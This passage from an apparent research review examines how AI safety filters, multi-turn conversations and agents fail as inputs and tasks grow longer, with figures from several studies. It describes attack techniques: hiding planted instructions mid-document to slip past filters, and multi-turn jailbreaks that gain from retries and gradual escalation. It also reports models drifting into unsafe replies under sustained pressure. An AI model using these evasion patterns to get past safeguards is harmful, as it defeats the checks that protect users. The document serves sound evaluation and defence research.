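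These results do not show how the errors grow with length. The best evidence on that comes from *LongGuard*, which covers filters for harmful content in general. Chen and colleagues tested 15 filters, counting strict and loose settings separately, at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words.

The two tests mentioned earlier separate the effect of dilution from that of absolute length. The main test surrounds a harmful passage with Wikipedia text, while the control fills the whole input with copies of the passage.

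In the main test, the filters caught 76% of harmful inputs at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. In the control, they caught 85% and 68%. By simple subtraction, dilution accounts for about 33 points of the drop in the main test and absolute length for the rest. This division is rough because repetition gives a filter many chances to notice the same passage, which could hide some of the effect of length.

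A further experiment on six filters supports the view that dilution plays a role. At lengths of 8,000 words and more, the filters caught 48% of harmful inputs. The rate rose to 70% when Chen and colleagues prevented the filters from attending to the filler. When the filters could attend only to a similar amount of filler, and not to the harmful passage, they still flagged 24% of the inputs, so some of the apparent detections are probably false alarms.

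Filters caught harmful passages more often at the start or end of a prompt than in the middle, and this gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. Planted instructions worked about as well in the middle of *LongPIBench*'s documents as at the end. If filters for planted instructions also miss more in the middle, an attacker could place instructions there to avoid detection with little loss of effectiveness.

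### A predictable average and unpredictable filters

Chen and colleagues write that detection falls steadily with length, but three of the 15 filters improved again at the longest inputs. The others declined at very different points. These are the percentages of harmful inputs that four of them caught:

| Filter | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
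| PolyGuard 7B | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64 | 47 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0.1 |

(At 32,768 words, 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors.)

The study did not include a held-out test, but its eight lengths are enough to try one by using the trend at shorter lengths to predict the rate at a longer one. PolyGuard's rate fell by about 2.5 percentage points with each fourfold increase in length up to 4,096 words. Extending that trend as a straight line against the logarithm of length predicts 83% at 32,768 words, but the measured rate was 50%. For Nemotron Guard V2, the same method predicts a rate below zero, but the measured rate was 25%.

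The average over filters is much easier to predict. Chen and colleagues report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for six filters. It was 81 at 512 words and fell seven points each time the length doubled, reaching 53 at 8,192 words. At that rate, it would be 46 at 16,384 words and 39 at 32,768, and the measured scores were 49 and 40.

This is a good forecast, probably because each filter fails abruptly at a different length, which makes the average change gradually. But a developer usually relies on one filter, and the average is little help in predicting the length at which that filter will fail.

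### Two remedies that need no training

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to improve the filters without retraining them. Chunked detection, which works with any filter, cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the filter on each and flags the whole input if the filter flags any piece. Attention-head sharpening, which requires access to the filter's internals, concentrates the attention of the few heads that best pick out harmful passages. They chose the settings for each input length using part of their data, then tested them on the rest and on four other test sets.

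Across the five test sets, chunking raised the average score of six filters by 22 points and sharpening raised it by 13. On the main set at 32,768 words, chunking raised the F1 score from 40 to 79, close to the 83 that the filters achieved unaided at 256 words. The best single setting for sharpening reached 56 at 32,768 words. Filters that already performed well gained little, and PolyGuard's average did not improve with chunking.

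With chunking, the filters also flagged 100% of many-shot jailbreaks, up from 74%. But that test set contains only attacks, so a filter that flagged everything would have done equally well. On the main set, which includes harmless inputs, the false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 29% with chunking and to 22% with sharpening.

### The price of checking in pieces

The increase in false alarms follows from the method. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless document of m pieces with probability

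1 − (1 − f)^m.

A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per piece would wrongly flag about 6.2% of clean documents that are 64 pieces long (1 − 0.999^64). If one document in 1,000 contained an attack and the filter caught every one, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Keeping false alarms to 1% of documents would require a rate of about 0.016% per piece. A text that fills a million-token window makes roughly 1,200 to 1,600 pieces of 512 words, and at 0.1% per piece the filter would wrongly flag 70% to 80% of such texts.

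The filters that Chen and colleagues tested had false-positive rates far above 0.1%. Six of the filters wrongly flagged an average of 14% of harmless inputs that fitted in a single piece, and 35% to 44% of those that took 64 pieces, depending on piece size. If the filters had wrongly flagged each piece independently at a rate of 14%, they would have flagged almost every harmless 64-piece document.

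The errors are therefore not both independent and equally likely. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues had removed any Wikipedia text that a group of filters flagged as unsafe, so most of the added pieces were less likely than usual to cause an alarm. Ordinary documents have not been screened this way, so their false-alarm rate could rise faster.

Larger pieces reduce false alarms but bring back dilution. Liu and colleagues found this trade-off when they cut documents into segments. Longer segments led to more missed attacks and shorter ones to more false alarms, and no detector did well on both measures at any segment size.

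Checking a document in pieces can also be slow. In tests by Geng and colleagues, PromptLocate, which classifies a document segment by segment, cut attack success to 7% or less, but it took more than ten minutes per document, compared with about ten seconds for the model alone. When there was no attack, it removed so much harmless text that accuracy on a passage-finding task fell from 100% to 27%.

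PISanitizer, a method from Geng and colleagues, avoids separate checks. It tells a small model to obey any instructions in the document, then deletes the words that the model attends to most. This took about 1.8 seconds for several thousand tokens and kept attack success at 4% or less, with little loss of accuracy on most tasks. Geng and colleagues did not test the same documents at different lengths, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well in much longer ones.

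## Safety over long conversations

Most of the context in a long conversation is the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies, and both can influence the next reply. A model that has given in to a user once may be more likely to do so again. Each reply is also a new chance to fail, so long conversations would contain more failures than short ones even if the failure rate per reply never rose.

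### Failures per turn and per conversation

Suppose a model has a constant 1% chance of giving an unsafe reply at each turn, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in n turns is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 9.6% for 10 turns, 39.5% for 50 and 63.4% for 100. This total rises even though the model is no more likely to give an unsafe reply at turn 100 than at turn 1, so evidence that safety weakens during a conversation has to come from the rate per turn.

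A second model might start with a 0.04% chance of failure that grows by 0.04 percentage points each turn, reaching 2% at turn 50. About 40% of its 50-turn conversations would contain a failure, almost the same as for the first model. At 100 turns, however, 87% would contain a failure, compared with 63% for the first model. The failure rate at one conversation length is therefore a poor predictor of the rate at longer lengths.

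The rate of unsafe replies per turn can rise because the model's resistance gradually weakens or because the model keeps giving unsafe replies after its first failure. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving in at each turn and never goes back to refusing once it has given in. Across many conversations, 39.5% of its replies at turn 50 would be unsafe, up from 1% at turn 1, although its resistance before the first failure never changed. To distinguish the two explanations, a study needs to measure the hazard rate for the first unsafe reply (the chance of one at each turn, given none so far) and the rate at which the model goes back to refusing.

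### A study with up to 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured safety at each turn and kept measuring after the first failure. They tested three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

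The paper counts messages from both sides, so "depth 11" is the model's sixth reply and "depth 101" is its 51st. For the short conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two versions of every message, which gave a tree of 2,048 conversations. They built ten trees for each model and request. For the long conversations, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The table gives the percentage of safe replies. The last column gives the rate at reply 51 extrapolated from a power law through the first two rates.

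| Model and request | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 | Power-law forecast for reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 | 24 |

The failure rate per turn clearly rose, so the extra chances to fail can't fully explain the result. Most of the drop in the share of safe replies came early. If that share had kept falling at the same proportional rate as between replies 1 and 6, fewer than 1% of replies would have been safe at reply 51. The power law fits better but still predicts too few safe replies in five of the six rows.

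The slowdown may occur because some conversations are more resistant than others, which would make the hazard rate fall over time, as it can in survival models of agents. The models may also return to refusing after a failure, or the simulated user may become less effective. The rates at each turn can't distinguish between these explanations. Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations also consider the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery after partial compliance.

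The researchers caution that they did not isolate the effect of length, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier answers all grew together. They therefore describe the result as a decline under sustained persistence. As the conversations went on, Llama Guard labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the decline is unlikely to come from the user's messages becoming more openly harmful. However, the user can still pursue the original goal with a harmless-looking message that refers back to earlier ones.

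The study covers only two requests, and the rates for the first reply are imprecise. Gemma's 85% is 17 of 20 replies, two from each of ten trees, with a Wilson interval of 64% to 95%. The later falls are so large that this imprecision matters little. The judge is a more serious concern. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the increasingly adversarial conversation may influence its labels, which would distort the curve.

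### What extra turns add

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, compared conversations of different lengths more directly. They built 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims, and compared them with single prompts written for the same aims. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than the single prompts, and the gap grew with the number of turns. They conclude that adding turns makes attacks more effective.

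That comparison has a selection effect. Song and colleagues had language models write scripts of randomly chosen lengths, kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of test model and judge, and grouped them by the number of turns "required for a successful jailbreak". The single prompts came from a different generator and apparently were not filtered in the same way. Suppose one script in five works reliably at any length, including single prompts. Keeping only those scripts would give a success rate near 100% at every length, against 20% for unfiltered single prompts, even if the extra turns had no effect. The gap could also grow with length if aims that short scripts failed to achieve ended up in the groups with more turns, because single prompts would also do worse on those aims.

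A smaller test avoids most of this problem. Song and colleagues had the same generators turn 50 new harmful requests into scripts of two to six turns and seven to ten turns. The low success rates suggest that they did not filter these scripts. The figures are percentages.

| Model attacked | Original request, one turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
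| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The average rises from 10% to 17% and then stays at about 16%. That rise may have little to do with the number of turns, because the original requests were plain, while the scripts came from models trained to write attacks. But those models had trained mainly on scripts of two to six turns, and their longer scripts strayed slightly further from the original request, so the test may understate how effective attacks with seven to ten well-written turns could be.

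Attackers who adapt to each reply can also use extra exchanges to retry a message or start again. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much this affects published success rates. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours with two budgets. The generous one kept each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. The tight one allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Zhang and colleagues scored the results with each attack's own judge and also with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. These are the success rates on GPT-5, in per cent:

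| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Tight budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Tight budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

With both controls, Chain of Attack falls from first place to third and Crescendo rises from last to second. The tight budget cuts turns, retries and restarts together, so it doesn't show the effect of turns alone. But the success rate of Crescendo, which gradually steers a conversation towards its goal, changed by no more than five percentage points on any of the four models. The attacks whose success rates fell most could backtrack repeatedly, restart or switch approaches. Much of the benefit of a large budget therefore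 seems to come from extra attempts rather than longer conversations.

What the attacker writes appears to matter more. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's method of writing messages with those of other attacks, the attack succeeded much less often. Changing the rules for rewording, retrying and restarting had a smaller effect.

Adaptive attacks may also be harder to defend against. Two studies tested NBF, a defence that tracks the whole dialogue and is meant to stop it from moving towards unsafe replies. In Song and colleagues' study, NBF cut the success rate of fixed scripts on GPT-4.1 mini from 71% to 19%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, it cut the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack on GPT-4o only from 84% to 81%. The studies used different models and judges, so this comparison is only suggestive.

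Song and colleagues also checked an earlier version of Llama Guard against human labels. That version wrongly flagged 60% of harmless replies from the DeepSeek model but only 2% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier whose errors vary this much between models could easily make different errors on early and late replies.

### Developers' tests of long conversations

OpenAI described the problem publicly, without giving failure rates, before these studies appeared. In its post *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), the company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many more messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

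In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in long conversations. The test conversations were based on real-world scenarios and selected because they were likely to cause failures. The post does not define reliability. A rate of 95% could mean that 5% of conversations contained at least one failure. It could also mean that 5% of replies were unsafe, in which case 92% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply if failures were independent.

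OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (4 May 2026) reports the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy during an extended conversation with a simulated user. On self-harm, the scores were 84.2% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 97.6% for GPT-5.2, 92.4% for GPT-5.3 and 91.3% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considered the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 scores largely comparable.

Models with very different patterns of failure could all score 91.3%. If failures were independent, 84% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one. If they were all concentrated in a few conversations, the figure could be as low as 8.7%. The average also doesn't show whether failures happened early or late. These figures don't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because OpenAI makes the tests deliberately difficult.

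Some tests start with a conversation that has already gone wrong. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI said its offline tests typically use very long conversations seeded with undesired behaviour from past models. Anthropic runs a similar stress test on real conversations that had already become concerning. These tests measure whether a model can recover from a bad history, but not how often it would have produced that history itself. In Anthropic's separate multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%.

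A long conversation can also contain warning signs, such as earlier distress, that should make the model more careful with a question that would look ordinary in isolation. OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) that safe responses in long conversations of this kind had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how many failures remained. OpenAI also introduced short safety notes that carry relevant information from one conversation to the next.

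OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both kinds of measure. For simulated users in distress, OpenAI again scores each message and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas tested. For multi-turn jailbreaks, it gives an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if all n fail. This score tends to fall as n grows, even if the model's failure rate per attempt is constant.

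Safety has not improved steadily from version to version. In June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Anthropic described the multi-turn behaviour of the later Claude Opus 5 as similar to that of Opus 4.8.

### Separating turns, tokens and content

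A better experiment would end every conversation with the same request and vary only what comes before it. Four comparisons would cover the main possibilities:

| Possible cause | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | The same transcript as 50 separate turns or pasted into one message | Text and number of tokens |
| Tokens | Short or long messages | Number of turns and subject |
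| Escalation | Harmless, repetitive or escalating user messages | Number of turns and tokens |
| Earlier concessions | Refusals or compliant answers as the model's past replies | The user's messages |

Comparing content is especially important because adding turns can make a model safer, as adding harmless exchanges did for two of the four models Dai and Patel tested.

To measure the effect at several points in one conversation, researchers could copy the conversation at turns 5, 10, 20 and 50 and put the fixed request only in the copies, so that it doesn't influence the rest of the original. They should also send the request with no history. Chain of Attack already makes a similar comparison to select its next move, using the model's reply in the conversation and a reply generated without the history.

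Researchers should assign requests to context lengths at random rather than group them by the length at which an attack worked, and they should allow the same number of attempts in every condition. The judge should see only the final request and the reply, so that the preceding messages can't affect its verdict. If the final request makes sense only in context, the judge would also need a fixed description of the aim.

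Such a study would need about 430 independent conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% at the 5% significance level. Scripted histories would make the comparisons fair, but real users respond to what the model writes. A second set of conversations with an adaptive user could test whether a curve fitted to the scripted ones, or to the first 20 turns, predicts the failure rate at turn 50.

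## Failure rates of agents over long tasks

An agent working on a long task, like a model in a long conversation, can fail at every step, and one mistake can lead to another. But an error message or a failed test can also reveal a mistake in time to fix it. Most of the available data record only whether an agent finished each task, and researchers disagree about what they can infer from such data about the hazard rate.

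### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, estimated the times for 21 others, and ran each agent about eight times on every task. They then fitted the curve

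p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the agent's success rate, t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls. The parameter h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the human time at which the curve passes through one half. For OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, it was about 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In this literature, the minutes in time horizons and hazard rates are minutes of human work. A horizon of 110 minutes does not mean that the agent works for 110 minutes, and it implies no particular number of steps or tokens.

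Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were a quarter to a sixth as long as those at 50%. They had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

### A half-life for agents

Why should an agent that can do an eight-hour task fail at a 16-hour one, if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answered that it has to succeed at both. If the hazard rate is a constant λ per minute, the chance of completing a task of length t is

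S(t) = e^(−λt),

and each agent has a half-life of ln 2/λ, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and a task ten times as long has the tenth power of it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would therefore succeed 81% of the time on tasks twice as long and 35% on tasks ten times as long. From a starting rate of 50%, the figures are 25% and 0.1%.

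The formula also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across all the agents, his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

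The human data did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at correcting errors. Ord also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

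### Hazards that seem to fall

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale, and κ determines whether the hazard stays constant (κ = 1), falls (κ < 1) or rises (κ > 1) during the task. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord put κ at around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people, and concluded that an agent's hazard probably declines as it works.

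The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The Weibull curve uses κ = 0.6. METR's curve uses β = 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
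| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

The Weibull curve predicts higher success rates than the constant hazard model on long tasks and lower rates on short ones. It differs little from METR's curve between one and ten hours, but the two give very different time horizons at 99% reliability. When the curves are fitted to the data, that gap is even larger, a factor of 20. METR's curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible before considering the data, and he regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

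Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, any hazard per human minute will appear to fall over the 2-to-30-minute range, whatever happens during a run.

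### When tasks differ in difficulty

A more basic objection to reading these curves as hazards is that each METR task has only one length, so the ten-minute and twenty-minute tasks are different tasks. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that such data cannot distinguish a hazard that falls during each task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Ord had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote.

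Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per minute, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.2. The average hazard at the start is 0.105. After ten minutes, 90.5% of runs on easy tasks have not yet failed, but only 13.5% of runs on hard tasks. The average hazard among the survivors is now

(0.905 × 0.01 + 0.135 × 0.2) / (0.905 + 0.135) ≈ 0.035.

After half an hour, the average hazard has fallen by nearly 90%, to 0.011. The hazard of each task never changed, but almost all the runs on hard tasks have failed and so no longer count toward the average.

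In this example, the agent completes 52% of ten-minute tasks and 42% of twenty-minute tasks. Squaring the ten-minute rate would predict 27% for the twenty-minute tasks. The squaring rule holds for the easy tasks and the hard tasks separately, but not for their average success rate.

The same ambiguity affects real horizon curves. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with β of at most 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it typically was in METR's data. The hazard could even rise within every task. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies a hazard with a common Weibull shape k. A fitted κ of 0.6 then shows only that k is at least 0.6, so k could be 1 or 2, and measuring the curve more precisely would not determine which.

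### What repeated runs can add

Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information, because it can show whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the example, two runs of the same ten-minute task both succeed with probability (0.905² + 0.135²)/2, or 42%. If all ten-minute tasks were equally hard, the probability would be 0.52², or 27%.

The 42% is also exactly the success rate for a single run of a twenty-minute task. With constant hazards, getting through ten minutes twice is as risky as getting through twenty minutes once. More generally, if the hazard within each task has Weibull shape k, then

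P(two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k)·t).

Zhao estimates k from how far apart the two curves are. If the factor 2^(1/k) is below 2, the hazard rises during a task, and if it is above 2, the hazard falls. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, compared single runs with sets of four. The 50% horizon for succeeding in all four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding in a single run. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, so in Zhao's model the result corresponds to a k of about 1.6 and a rising hazard.

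Zhao's reanalysis used two public releases of METR's data, with roughly 42,000 and 24,000 runs. None of the main analyses gave statistically clear evidence that the hazard falls for any model, and some gave evidence that it rises for the models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. Runs launched together could agree because of a shared technical problem, which would look like a rising hazard, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. The interval for k was then entirely above 1 for all five of these models in the older release and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. This evidence disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer release that people had been timed on. There was then no clear evidence of a rise for any of the ten models, even with all pairs of runs included.

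These estimates also rely on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. This could easily be false, because a ten-hour programming task may involve a larger codebase from the first minute than a short task does. If long tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length, and the estimate of k is too high. Zhao proves that this kind of violation cannot be detected from data on final outcomes, however many times each task is run.

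### The same steps in a longer task

Testing the prefix assumption requires a record of whether the agent was still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and ideally the same task at two lengths. Zhao built such a test from chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. The prompt lists the numbers needed for every step. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version, so the model has to do the same first 24 calculations in both.

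In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Success also dropped in three further experiments on new chains. The largest drop was for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. Some of those longer runs gave no readable answer, but counting those runs as correct up to step 48 would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

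Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, though they added only 144 tokens, and about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B also wrote more when the lists were longer, so it is unclear whether the model had trouble finding the right number or lost track during its own reasoning.

The step-level records also allow a direct test of whether the hazard is constant within a run, without assumptions about other task lengths. If it were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would equal the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, the chance of getting all 48 right was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that, so on at least some chains the second half was much riskier than the first. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and posed the rest as a new task, the error rate fell back to about that of a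 short task.

Here the hazard rises instead of falling. However, the result comes from two small models doing arithmetic without tools, where a single wrong step spoils everything after it. An agent that can run tests and undo its work may behave quite differently.

### Chains of steps and hard steps

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran a comparable test on agents that use tools. The agents attempted chains of dependent software requests, and also attempted each segment of a chain separately. If segments succeed or fail independently, the success rate for a whole chain should equal the product of the rates for its segments. This prediction was almost exactly right for chains of two segments, but for chains of 20 it was 41.4%, while the agents achieved 74.4%.

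Agents may therefore be better at long chains than their success rates on separate segments suggest, though part of the gap comes from the grading. The benchmark grades a chain on its final result and the earlier results that later steps depend on, so an agent could make a minor error mid-chain without losing credit. A segment done separately has to pass all of its own checks. Extrapolating to longer chains is still risky, since a prediction that was correct at two segments was wrong by 33 points at 20.

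An average failure rate per step can also hide large differences between steps. *LEAD* (2026) compared two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step for puzzles of up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on larger puzzles a few had error rates above 50%, even for GPT-5.2. The model tended to make the same mistake each time it reached one of these steps, so a majority vote over many attempts didn't help. For such a puzzle, the number of hard steps probably predicts failure better than the total number of steps does.

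### Errors that lead to more errors

If one error makes the next more likely, the hazard depends on earlier errors as well as on the number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this. In the closest thing to a controlled experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of their earlier steps. Accuracy on later steps fell. The effect may be smaller in reasoning models. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a position paper that discusses the same experiments, Qwen3 stayed relatively stable at turn 100 in thinking mode.

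Other evidence is weaker because researchers only observed errors and did not introduce them. In one study of a coding agent, GPT-4's edits to a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made the model more likely to fail again, or it may just have happened on a harder file. The second explanation is the mixture problem again, because a difference in difficulty between files would look like a change during the run.

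Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery from errors could matter. A run is either clean, contaminated by an error that the agent can still fix, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r and fails with probability b. With q = 3% and b = 5%, about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps if agents never recover (r = 0), compared with about 64% if r = 25%, even though q is the same in both cases.

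The hazard in this model starts at zero because a run has to be contaminated before it can fail. It then climbs towards 3% per step without recovery, or about 0.5% with recovery. The hazard can therefore rise even if the agent doesn't get worse at individual steps. The three probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them in this form for a real agent.

### How often agents recover

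Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error that led to the failure typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error, such as a web page with the correct fact, appeared in the record before the end, but in 60 of these no agent acted on it. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error.

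The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which an agent fixed its mistake and succeeded. It therefore can't show that agents never recover, and the recovery rate r can't be calculated from it. The median is also early partly because the method looks for the earliest error that contributed to the failure. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and the step it chose was within one step of a human label in 59% of the 88 runs where the two could be compared.

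Agents seem to recover more readily when they get a clear signal that they have failed. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival environment, most agents eventually got past explicit errors, though often only after much trial and error. They were worse at remembering details from the instructions over a long run when no error message prompted them. A benchmark with clear error messages may therefore overestimate how well agents would do on tasks that lack such messages.

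Failure can also make runs longer. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failed attempts to fix software. The agent had reached the right code but then lost its way in 63.7% of the longest quarter of runs and 21.7% of the shortest quarter. Most of the difference came from agents that kept making confused, repeated attempts, which would have lengthened their runs. The number of steps an agent takes is therefore a poor measure of the length of the task it was given.

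### Breakdowns without a full context window

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found little evidence that agents fail late in a run because their context window has filled up. Nine models ran a simulated vending-machine business, with up to 2,000 messages and typically around 25 million tokens per run. Each decision was easy, such as ordering stock or setting a price, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock the machine with goods that had not yet arrived, decided that the business had failed, and eventually tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

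The timing of these breakdowns did not clearly correlate with when the context window became full. This is evidence against a sudden failure when the agent first starts to lose old messages. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of context length in general, because in most experiments the agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes, so the context stayed at about the same length for most of each run. There were also only five runs per model, and the models are now old.

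### Survival analysis of individual steps

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for the time until an event, works much better when researchers know the step at which each run failed. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded that step for 84,540 runs with eight small or older models. The task imitates a well-known psychology experiment with children. At each of 20 steps, the agent can either take one marshmallow and stop, or wait. If it waits until the end, it gets two. Taking the marshmallow early counts as a failure.

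Survival was estimated with the Kaplan–Meier method, which at each step multiplies the survival rate so far by the share of remaining runs that don't fail at that step. A run that reaches the end without failing counts as having survived at least 20 steps, with no assumption about later steps. Here, 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow at the first opportunity, while the average hazard (the share of remaining runs that fail at a given step) was below 1% at later steps.

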